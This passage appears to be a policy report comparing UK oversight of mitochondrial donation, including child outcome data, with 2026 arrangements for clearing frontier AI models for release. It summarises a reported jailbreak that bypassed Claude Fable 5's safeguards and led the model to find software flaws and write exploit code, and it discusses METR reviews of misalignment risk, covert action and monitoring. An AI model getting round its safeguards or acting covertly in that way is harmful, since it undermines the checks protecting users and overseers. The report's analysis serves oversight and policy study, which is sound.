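In *Babies born with DNA from three people hailed as breakthrough*, the sociologist Cathy Herbrand suggested that the results might be cause for excitement, disappointment and concern all at once. Newcastle had carried out PNT for only 19 women in eight years, fewer than the early estimate of 10 to 20 families a year.

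### Mutation levels in the eight children

The team measured mutated mitochondrial DNA in every baby's blood, and in the urine of all but the twins. Its standard test detects levels above 3%. A more sensitive method found traces in the blood of three babies who had tested negative on the standard test. Those results appear here in brackets.

| Child | Mother's mutation | Disease in the family | Mother's highest level | Blood at birth | Urine at birth |
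|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girl | m.4300A>G | Heart muscle disease | Homoplasmic | 5% | 9% |
| Boy | m.4300A>G | Heart muscle disease | Homoplasmic | Not detected (0.06%) | Not detected |
| Boy | m.3260A>G | Heart muscle disease | 94% | 16% | 20% |
| Girl | m.3460G>A | Sight loss | 89% | Not detected (0.17%) | Not detected |
| Girl | m.11778G>A | Sight loss | 82% | Not detected (0.09%) | Not detected |
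| Identical twin boys | m.11778G>A | Sight loss | Homoplasmic | Not detected | Not available |
| Girl | m.11778G>A | Sight loss | Homoplasmic | 12% | 13% |

Six of the children had blood levels of mutated mitochondrial DNA at least 95% lower than the levels in their mothers' eggs. The other two had levels 76.5% and 88% lower. All eight were well below the level of about 60% at which many mitochondrial diseases appear. But two were far above the 5% target the expert panel had used, and a third exceeded it in her urine.

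The two high readings probably arose after the embryologists finished their work. The team tested 62 PNT embryos unsuitable for treatment and found an average of 1.2% maternal mitochondrial DNA, with a maximum of 3.9%. Staff also score each transfer from 1 to 4 for how much of the mother's cell fluid comes across. The transfers that produced the two children with high readings scored 1 and 2, no worse than others that led to babies with almost none of the mutation.

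Hyslop and colleagues suggest two explanations. The mother's mitochondrial DNA may have copied itself faster than the donor's, as some researchers suspect happened in the stem cell lines that reverted. Or the small amount carried over may have been spread unevenly, with more in the few cells that later formed the baby.

Blood and urine may also be a poor guide to the rest of the body. The mother of the boy with 16% had 36% mutated DNA in her blood, 79% in her urine and 94% in her muscle, so a blood test alone would have badly understated the level in her muscle. Her son's blood and urine readings were much closer, but nobody has reported the level in his muscles or heart. In a 2021 study of macaques born after MST, Ma and colleagues found one animal whose maternal mitochondrial DNA had risen from almost nothing to as much as 17% in some internal organs.

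The two girls with detectable levels also risk passing the mutation on, as Callaway (2025) noted in a *Nature* news report. If the eggs of the girl with 12% also average 12%, at most one in five could reach 60%, by the arithmetic behind the 5% target. The real share would normally be much lower, and she could have her embryos tested.

### Illnesses after birth

Five of the children have had no reported medical problems, and a sixth had a urinary infection that cleared up with antibiotics. The other two had more serious illnesses.

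One girl began having brief startles at seven months. Doctors diagnosed myoclonic epilepsy of infancy, a rare condition that usually goes away by itself, and the startles stopped without treatment after three months. The standard tests had found none of her mother's mutation in her blood or urine, so a return of the inherited disease is an unlikely cause.

The second case is harder to interpret. The girl's mother had heart disease and was homoplasmic for m.4300A>G, a mutation that thickens and weakens the heart muscle. During the pregnancy her blood fats rose to about 40 times the upper limit of normal. The baby had jaundice, a fatty liver and high blood fats, which a low-fat diet corrected within three months. At about four months a heart scan showed an enlarged left ventricle, and cardiologists found an abnormally fast rhythm.

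Two independent cardiologists concluded that the fast rhythm had enlarged the heart. Drugs returned it to normal, and doctors have been slowly reducing the dose. The mutation is not known to cause this kind of rhythm problem, and its level in the girl's blood had fallen from 5% to undetectable by 18 months. Sequencing her genome revealed no other inherited cause.

McFarland and colleagues give three reasons why such cases are hard to trace to a cause. IVF itself is associated with more heart defects, some mitochondrial mutations cause complications in pregnancy, and high blood fats in the mother can affect a baby's heart. One child born after embryo testing, whose mother had diabetes, also had a heart defect. The evidence doesn't show that PNT caused the girl's illness, but there are too few children to rule it out.

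### The statistics of eight healthy children

None of the eight children has mitochondrial disease, but that alone says little about how often the treatment fails. Suppose a proportion *p* of all children born after PNT would develop the disease. The chance that eight unrelated children would all escape it is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself eight times. The highest rate that could still produce this result at least 5% of the time is:

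1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31

Eight healthy children are therefore still compatible with a true rate as high as 31%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 59 healthy children, that limit would fall to 5%. At Newcastle's rate of about one child a year, reaching 59 would take another half-century.

Even the 31% limit is too favourable. The identical twins came from one embryo, so the sample is effectively seven, which raises the limit to 35%. Five of the eight children were at risk of a sight disease that often starts in young adulthood and that many carriers never develop, so good vision in a toddler is almost no evidence that the treatment worked. If only the three children from families with heart disease could have fallen ill by now, the limit is 63%.

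The same problem applies to reversion. If complete reversion were as common in pregnancies as in the stem cell lines, about 16%, there would be about a 30% chance of seeing none in seven pregnancies. A trial in Greece reported maternal mitochondrial DNA levels of 40–60% in one of six babies born after MST for infertility, so a large rise in a living child is possible.

The measured levels of mutated mitochondrial DNA are much stronger evidence than the count of healthy children. Without donation, a homoplasmic woman's child would have had a level of 100%, so researchers don't need a comparison group. When such children are born with 12%, 5% or none, the treatment has clearly changed what they inherited. The case that they will stay healthy rests on what doctors know about the levels at which each disease appears, and on the children's own levels remaining stable as they grow.

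Animal research published since the treatment began gives some support. The expert panel dropped its request for a test of PNT in a primate in 2013. Li and colleagues later produced four healthy macaques by PNT, according to a paper that the HFEA (2024) prepared for its scientific advisers. The animals lived for more than two years, and their share of maternal mitochondrial DNA stayed stable, at between 3.8% and 6.7%. The study appeared about seven years after the HFEA approved the first patient. Its success suggests that the experiment was difficult rather than impossible, although results from four animals are nearly as uncertain statistically as those from the children.

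The power Parliament created in 2008 covered techniques "designed to prevent" serious mitochondrial disease. The Newcastle researchers now describe PNT as a way to reduce the risk. Mary Herbert, who led the embryo research, said in the Newcastle Hospitals announcement that further work was meant to close the gap between risk reduction and prevention. Describing PNT as risk reduction fits the results, and the panel had already done so in 2016.

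### Follow-up and consent

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommended that any clinic offering mitochondrial donation arrange long-term follow-up. According to the Council's *Media coverage of mitochondrial DNA transfer techniques in the UK*, the HFEA included this in its licensing guidance. The clinic's licence conditions require it to offer women close monitoring in pregnancy and follow-up of their children. Newcastle measures the mutation at birth and checks development at 18 months. After the case of the girl with the fast heart rhythm, it added a heart examination for every child at three to six months.

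Parents decide whether their children take part in these checks. So far the parents of children born after PNT have cooperated well, and the team has a blood result for all eight children. Staff also encouraged parents who had embryo testing at the same clinic to have their children's levels measured, but these parents were less willing or less interested, and results exist for only 10 of 18 children.

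Women can also decline tests during pregnancy. The expert panel had counted on those tests to help manage the risk of reversion, but every PNT patient in the study declined them. The first measurement therefore came after birth, too late for parents to act on the result. A woman who has waited years for a pregnancy has understandable reasons to refuse a test that could endanger it, so the panel should have relied less on this safeguard.

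Follow-up has also been short. Only two children had completed the 18-month developmental assessment, and both had normal results. The manuscript gave the oldest child's age as five, but the published abstract left it out. The most informative results for the families with sight loss will come when the children are adults, and by then researchers will need the children's own consent.

If a child's mutation level rises after birth, doctors can treat the symptoms but cannot remove the mitochondria that carry the mutation. The HFEA could stop approving new patients, but that would protect only families who had not yet been treated. Follow-up therefore helps mainly later patients, and only if the results reach the people making decisions.

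### Two years of unpublished results

The public learned of the first births from the *Guardian*, after the HFEA answered the newspaper's freedom of information request in May 2023. The regulator confirmed that between one and four children had been born by April, BioNews reported. It withheld the exact number to protect the families' privacy, according to Genomics Education Programme's *All about mitochondria*. The HFEA (2023) added that the Newcastle team hoped to publish in peer-reviewed journals "shortly", but the papers did not appear until 26 months later.

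The HFEA was better informed than the public during that time. The clinic's staff briefed its scientific advisory committee in January 2022, July 2023 and October 2024, and four committee members visited Newcastle in December 2023. The HFEA (2024) described this as "a visit of support" and not an inspection. Nine patients had completed the programme by then, and the visitors were reassured by what they saw.

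At the committee's next meeting, in February 2024, members worried that the lack of publications could encourage inappropriate use of the technique abroad and make it harder for Newcastle to win research funding. The chair replied that the law does not require clinics to publish their research, so the HFEA could not make publication a condition of the licence. By 11 September 2024 the clinic had still published nothing on its patients.

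The following month the team gave the committee its figures for births and pregnancies. The HFEA (2024) minutes omit them "to protect patient confidentiality", so outside scientists could not examine them. The minutes record that no living child had shown "complete reversion" and that the committee had no concerns, but readers could not tell whether there had been a partial reversion. One committee member worked at the Newcastle clinic, which he declared. Two others had served on the 2016 expert panel, as had the invited expert, Robin Lovell-Badge.

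Confidentiality was a valid reason for caution, because these diseases are so rare that even a small published count can help a journalist or relative identify a family. There was also a case for waiting for follow-up data, since readers could easily have overinterpreted results on newborns alone.

Neither reason justifies withholding everything. The clinic could have reported how many women it had treated, how many embryos survived PNT and how much maternal mitochondrial DNA the unused embryos contained, without revealing anything about a child. The 2025 papers gave each mother's age and mutation and each child's sex and test results, which are far more identifying than the number of births. The Center for Genetics and Society called the secrecy disturbing because the work involved "actual pregnancies and babies". That criticism was fair, even though the regulator was receiving results in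 private.

A law could solve most of the problem by requiring a licensed clinic to publish combined results at fixed intervals and to withhold details about individual children until their families agree. Parliament would have to add this duty. The HFEA has proposed wider reforms of fertility law, but according to minutes of an HFEA meeting in May 2026, its chair was disappointed that the government had left them out of that year's King's Speech, which sets out planned legislation.

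### Effects on the rules

The expert panel had expected the first births to guide later decisions about who could have the treatment. In its statement on the births, the HFEA welcomed the results and said it would continue to assess each application, but announced no change to the eligibility criteria or to the standards for embryologists.

The results support keeping eligibility narrow. The team examined 67 fertilised eggs from 10 heteroplasmic patients after removing the nuclear DNA. Only three of the eggs, each from a different woman, had less than 30% mutated mitochondrial DNA, the level Newcastle prefers for embryo testing. The clinic was therefore right that embryo testing was unlikely to help these patients. Women with a good chance through embryo testing still have little reason to switch to mitochondrial donation, since the highest level of mutated DNA measured in a child after testing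 was 7%.

Stricter standards for embryologists would probably not have prevented the two high readings, because the standards limit carryover in embryos and Newcastle's unused embryos were well within those limits. The more relevant rule may be the HFEA's ban on measuring mutated DNA in PNT embryos intended for treatment. Lifting it would let the clinic spot an unusually high level before transfer, but removing cells can harm an embryo, and a test at that stage would miss any later rise. Now that the HFEA has results from pregnancies, it should ask its advisers to weigh the benefit of testing against these drawbacks.

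In 2026 the HFEA was rechecking the more than 2,000 conditions for which it allows embryo testing, because better treatments may mean that some no longer meet the legal test of seriousness. Expert reviewers were due to report to its board that autumn. Mitochondrial donation has no fixed date for a similar review. A new expert panel could examine the children's results together with the laboratory work published since 2016.

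## How frontier AI models are cleared for release today

Neither the United States nor the European Union requires a developer to get permission before releasing a frontier model. The developer tests the model, judges the results against its own safety policy and chooses the release date. European and Californian law require it to document and disclose some of that work. Under an executive order of June 2026, US officials may examine a model for up to 30 days before release if the developer agrees. Ten days after the president signed that order, however, the government used export law to force one company's newest models off the market. The government has not published the criteria it uses to judge models.

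### Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Most of the text, which appears in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), concerns the defence of computer networks:

- **Section 1** sets out the policy of promoting AI innovation and security without "overly burdensome regulation".
- **Section 2** gives agencies 30 or 60 days to strengthen federal networks, help hospitals, banks and utilities get defensive tools, and set up a clearinghouse for software flaws.
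- **Section 3** covers the release of frontier models.
- **Section 4** makes it a priority to prosecute people who use AI to break into computers.
- **Section 5** preserves the powers that agencies already have and gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court.

Section 3 required a group of agencies to develop a classified set of tests to measure how well a model can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", and must consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. Agencies may share the results with developers "as appropriate".

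The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with AI companies. It lets a developer ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government early access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will receive it before everyone else.

Under the order, early access starts 30 days before the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", which may be well before the public launch. Many summaries instead describe it as 30 days before release. If a company planned to give its model to selected security firms on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, officials could examine it from about 1 September, two months before the public launch.

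An unsigned draft from May allowed up to 90 days. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The signed version also added the commerce secretary to the officials the agencies must consult.

The order gives officials no power to refuse a release when the 30 days end. It also covers only cyber capability, so a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon would not be designated if it was poor at hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that the order does not define a covered frontier model and that the review will have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

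Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in "this section" authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Because the disclaimer applies only to section 3, and section 5 leaves every other legal power intact, it does not guarantee that the government will never block a model.

### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped to attack Fable's safeguards before the launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks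 a wide range of forbidden abilities at once.

On the afternoon of 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a specific company that it needs an export licence. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that Anthropic now needed a licence to supply either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could still supply American customers, but it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

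The letter gave no details of the danger, and Anthropic said officials had described their evidence only verbally. The company later traced the decision to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards through prompting. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company gave the same tasks to other models, many less capable ones found the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. If that is right, the Amazon report was weak grounds for withdrawing Fable, because an attacker could have got the same help from models that stayed on sale. The expert panel on mitochondrial donation similarly judged the new techniques against embryo testing.

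But this account comes from the company that lost its product. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted that the government did not publish its letter. Officials may have had evidence that Anthropic did not see. If the government had published its reasons, even without the technical details, outsiders could have compared the two accounts.

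Anthropic and the government also appeared to disagree about how well a safeguard has to resist jailbreaks. Anthropic had said at launch that narrow jailbreaks were unavoidable and that it aimed to make serious ones rare and expensive. It argued that requiring every company to withdraw a model over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The government never said publicly how much resistance it would accept.

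Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests. It blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also refused harmless programming requests more often. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit, examined the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extremely strong.

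The government restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June. Four days later, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for either Mythos 5 or Fable 5 (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 became available again on 1 July. Bove (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Lutnick had confirmed the licensing change on X. Lutnick's post described officials working with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

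Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposal has four criteria:

1. how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do;
2. how many kinds of attack it helps with;
3. how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
4. how easily other people could find it.

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. With an agreed scale, both sides could have known in advance whether such a finding justified a withdrawal, but companies would be writing a standard for their own products.

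### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned an open launch of its GPT-5.6 models for 26 June. At the government's request, it instead began with what *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) calls a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners. The company wrote that it did not believe such a process should become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from developers and cyber defenders. It called the preview a short-term step while it worked with officials on a repeatable process.

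Accounts of the government's role differ. OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that the administration was approving access customer by customer. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) gave a similar account, based on what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff. TechSpot attributed the concerns to two White House offices and could find no eligibility criteria for customers. Officials were granting permission if they could remove names from the list of partners; otherwise, OpenAI was still making the decision.

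OpenAI's own tests had put the flagship model below the highest danger level in its safety policy. The model found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not build a complete working attack without human help. OpenAI warned that such thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model, which was one of its reasons for a phased release. The administration allowed a broad launch on 8 July, twelve days after the preview began.

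### Gold Eagle and the secret framework

In July the government announced Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that section 2 of the order had called for. Government agencies and companies use it to collect reports of flaws, check them and decide which to fix first. The White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) describes no role for it in approving models. Gold Eagle could still affect approval decisions, because a model that is good at finding flaws does less damage if engineers have already fixed those flaws.

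The framework for reviewing models was due on 1 August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that a White House official said it was complete by the deadline but would not describe its contents. The next day, officials presented it to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that those present agreed to it, although the public would not see it.

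What outsiders know comes mainly from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the fullest account:

- A covered model is a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition.
- Open models are outside it.
- During the 30-day review the developer limits its employees' access to the model, keeps it in a high-security environment and logs who uses it.
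- Officials from several agencies carry out the review, and no single office is in charge.
- Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release, not early versions.

The restrictions on employees help guard against harm before release. But a company may have used the model internally for months by the time it is nearly ready for release. The exclusion of open-weight models is harder to defend on safety grounds, since their developers cannot recall them.

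The framework is also being kept from companies that might want to take part. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that companies not invited to the meeting still knew little about it. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that some in the industry worried these companies would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued that the secrecy favours the large companies, which have read the rules. A coalition of groups from the left and right has asked for the framework to be published.

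Protect Democracy, a campaign group, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four federal bodies on 1 September. It also wants the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the reviews (*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). In its court motion, the group complained that the agencies had given no substantive response (Protect Democracy, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner, in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), listed questions that outsiders could not answer, including whether companies may still share models with foreign governments. That matters to Britain, whose institute helped to test Fable.

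The public has also lost a source of test results. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June *Wall Street Journal* report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order.

### Licensing in practice?

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the government now in effect licenses frontier models. He writes that officials decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. In his view, no single step amounts to licensing, but together they do. OpenAI accepted a limited release two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, and Conner thinks every other developer will have drawn the same lesson.

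He is more concerned about abuse. With no public rules, an administration could in theory give one political party early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other, or delay a company that competes with a favoured firm. He points out that the government was already fighting Anthropic in court over an attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk". He still accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he wants Congress to set the conditions.

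The opposing view starts from the text of the order, which the Congressional Research Service reads as broadly continuing a voluntary approach and "stopping short of formal licensing". A White House spokeswoman, quoted in IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*, called it a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry". The review period is also a third as long as in the May draft. Both interventions in June were short and took place before the framework existed, so officials may have been improvising while they wrote something more orderly.

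Some experts accept parts of both arguments. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), lawyers at Ropes & Gray call the order "voluntary in form" but stress how much machinery it creates. Michelle De Mooy, a policy consultant, considers security review before release reasonable in principle, but says in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that the order alone cannot compel a company to hand over a model.

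The disagreement is about what happens to a company that refuses. Fable launched without needing permission, which approval regulation would have required, and the government acted three days later, so this looks more like a product recall. The GPT-5.6 case is closer to licensing, because OpenAI held back a finished product until officials agreed to a full launch. The law did not require OpenAI to wait, but the company knew that the government had just shut down a competitor's models.

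Conner's description is therefore more accurate for the leading American companies, at least for the summer of 2026. The government can stop their models when it chooses, and the companies act accordingly. This arrangement is weaker than ordinary licensing in that it reaches only the developers officials choose to confront. It is also less fair, because an applicant for a normal licence knows the test and receives a decision it can challenge.

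There is good reason to keep the tests themselves secret, because publishing a benchmark would show attackers which abilities matter and could help developers train models to pass. The rest of the process need not be secret. De Mooy notes that export rules have long used simple public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while agencies kept their assessment methods classified. She proposes that the government do the same for AI, set a maximum review period after which release is the default, and give written reasons for any restriction. The default would put the burden on officials to finish on time. It would also risk releasing a model they did not yet fully understand, so they would need a lawful way to request more time.

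### What Europe and California require

The European Union's *AI Act* (2024) has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The developer must also test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

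Developers do not need the European Commission's consent to release a frontier AI model in the EU. Under a voluntary code of practice that several leading developers have signed, a company sends the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards by the time the model goes on sale, but it need not wait for a reply. The Commission's main powers apply after release. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model.

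California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks and outside evaluators' role in it.

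The Californian law also covers models that a company has not released. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state cannot delay a launch, but its attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is a small sum for a company with billions in revenue.

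Both laws therefore impose duties on developers before or at release but let them decide whether to release. A developer that honestly reports a serious risk may still release the model in California, and may do so in Europe unless the Commission finds grounds to intervene.

### The arrangements compared

The federal reviews were much faster than the British ones. Officials cleared GPT-5.6 for general release in twelve days, whereas the HFEA typically took about 15 weeks to approve treatment for one patient. But the Newcastle clinic knew which questions the HFEA's committee would ask, and the committee would have given reasons for a refusal. Anthropic, by contrast, had to work out from another company's report why it had lost its two newest products.

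| | Mitochondrial donation (UK) | Federal review (US) | AI Act (EU) | SB 53 (California) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Permission needed first?** | Yes, for the clinic and each patient | Not in law; sometimes in practice | No | No |
| **Published criteria** | Yes, though "significant" risk has no number | No; the benchmark is classified and the framework secret | Yes, for developers' duties; no fixed limit on risk | Yes, for disclosure; developers set their own risk limits |
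| **Independent panel** | Yes, though its last chair sat on the HFEA's board | None made public; officials carry out reviews | Yes, but it issues warnings and does not approve models | None; developers disclose their use of outside evaluators |
| **Legal basis** | Act of Parliament and regulations approved by both Houses | Executive order for reviews; export law for the June withdrawal | EU regulation | State law |
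| **Reasons given** | Yes, in published reviews and minutes without patients' details | None in public; Anthropic's letter gave no specifics | Yes, if the Commission restricts a model | No release decision to explain |
| **Appeal** | Yes, for licences; Newcastle won one in 2005 | None in the order | To the EU's courts | Developers can contest penalties in court |

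## Expert review and evidence thresholds for AI models

No government has published a list of experiments that a developer must complete before releasing a frontier model. The nearest thing to the British expert panel is METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and reviews developers' claims about them, but it has no official powers.

### METR and Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic periodically publishes its own estimate of how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. Part of its August *Risk Report* (2026) deals with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. A security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), pointed out that the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

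*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes a "relatively lightweight" review by three METR researchers, who worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any passage, but it removed nothing.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and training. They judged the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. Some examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

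Between 2011 and 2016, the British panel reviewed the same two mitochondrial donation techniques each time, so evidence accumulated. By contrast, METR's reassurance rests mainly on a model's limited ability, so reviewers have to start again when a more capable model appears.

METR had much more information for its next review, which covered the risk that AI will automate AI research. Anthropic supplied a private version of its report and extensive internal data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came late for an early warning, since METR published it on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it assessed.

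Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a reasonable worry. The British panel also relied on confidential submissions, but the main Newcastle and Oregon studies were in print before the HFEA's board decided. As far as outsiders know, Anthropic has no similar plan to publish. METR did at least list the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

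An earlier review came closer to the panel's practice of naming the experiments still needed. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to automate research and cause a catastrophe. Anthropic had based this claim partly on a survey of its own staff. METR found that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It asked for a larger, better-worded survey and for evidence that would give earlier warning.

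METR still accepted the conclusion because its own tests supported it, as did the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field. Some of that evidence appeared only after the model's release, so a regulator deciding whether to approve the model would not have had it.

METR therefore does part of the panel's job. It can identify gaps, but developers don't have to fill them before releasing a model. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a real check because it has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. The HFEA's panel was not fully independent either, but the regulator appointed it and the Newcastle clinic could not dismiss it.

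METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are evidence against the suggestion that it only endorses what it is shown, but they don't resolve the point about authority. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that since October a METR team has had access to Anthropic's systems similar to an employee's. This access should improve the evidence, but Anthropic can end it.

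A standing panel would also need to compare companies. METR tried this in a pilot review of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). All four companies took part voluntarily, but a law could make participation compulsory and let a public body choose the reviewers.

### Marginal risk: what to compare a new model with

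The panel on mitochondrial donation judged the technique against embryo testing. For AI, the usual equivalent is marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with search engines, existing models or hired experts. Anthropic used this argument in June, when it showed that smaller models on sale could find the same software flaws as Claude Fable 5.

Comparing a closed model with open-weight models prevents pointless bans, because withdrawing the closed model protects few people if a criminal can get equally good help from an open-weight model that nobody can recall. The comparison is also practical, since testers can set both models the same tasks.

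If each new model is compared with the previous one, the baseline changes with every release. If a regulator let each model raise the chance of a successful attack by up to 10% over its predecessor, the chance could more than double after eight releases (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14), even though no single increase looked large. Embryo testing was a more stable baseline, because approving PNT did not change how much mutated DNA doctors would accept in a tested embryo. An AI regulator could avoid this drift by fixing the baseline at a particular date or by adding an absolute limit.

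The method also fails when a model can do something new. Before Claude Mythos 5 launched, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of the group's hardest software tasks. It completed some that no public model had solved in METR's tests. Testers can compare the model only with people on those tasks, so they have to ask how many specialists would be needed, for how long and at what cost. A model that does in an afternoon what would take a skilled team a month adds a great deal of risk, even if the team could have done it.

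Past tolerance of a technology also doesn't prove that it is safe, as the comparison with embryo testing showed. An earlier AI model may have caused no known disaster because its safeguards worked, or because nobody capable of misusing it has tried yet.

### Capability thresholds

Developers' main alternative to a comparison is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a model must meet stricter safeguards or further review. To set one, a company:

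1. describes the dangerous ability, such as automating the work of its own researchers;
2. chooses tests that a model with that ability would pass and a weaker one would fail;
3. fixes the score that counts as crossing the threshold;
4. decides in advance what it will do when a model gets there.

The tests are usually the weak point. Laboratories could measure carryover of mitochondrial DNA as easily at 60% as at 2%, but an AI test stops being useful once models pass nearly all of it. METR could not put an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities with its 38 tasks, and said it would need more hard tasks to do so. It therefore relied on other evidence to conclude that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. By November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had warned in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving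 rapidly* that such abilities were "getting harder to measure".

Companies also write their own thresholds and can revise them as their models approach them. In August, Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, and listed the changes at the start of its report. The British panel also changed its list when it dropped the primate experiment. Outsiders could at least see both changes, but Anthropic, unlike the panel, was setting the standard for its own work.

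### Safety cases

If a model reaches a threshold for concern, a safety case is the argument that the company may still go ahead. A safety case is a structured set of claims, each supported by evidence, that together should show a system to be acceptably safe in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear power plants already have to write them.

The section on misalignment in Anthropic's August report follows this structure. It makes eight claims, and its argument depends mainly on these six. "Pervasive" misalignment would affect a model's behaviour almost everywhere, while "context-dependent" misalignment would affect it only in particular situations.

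| Claim | Anthropic's assessment |
|---|---|
| Models have strong abilities to act covertly | Unlikely |
| Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
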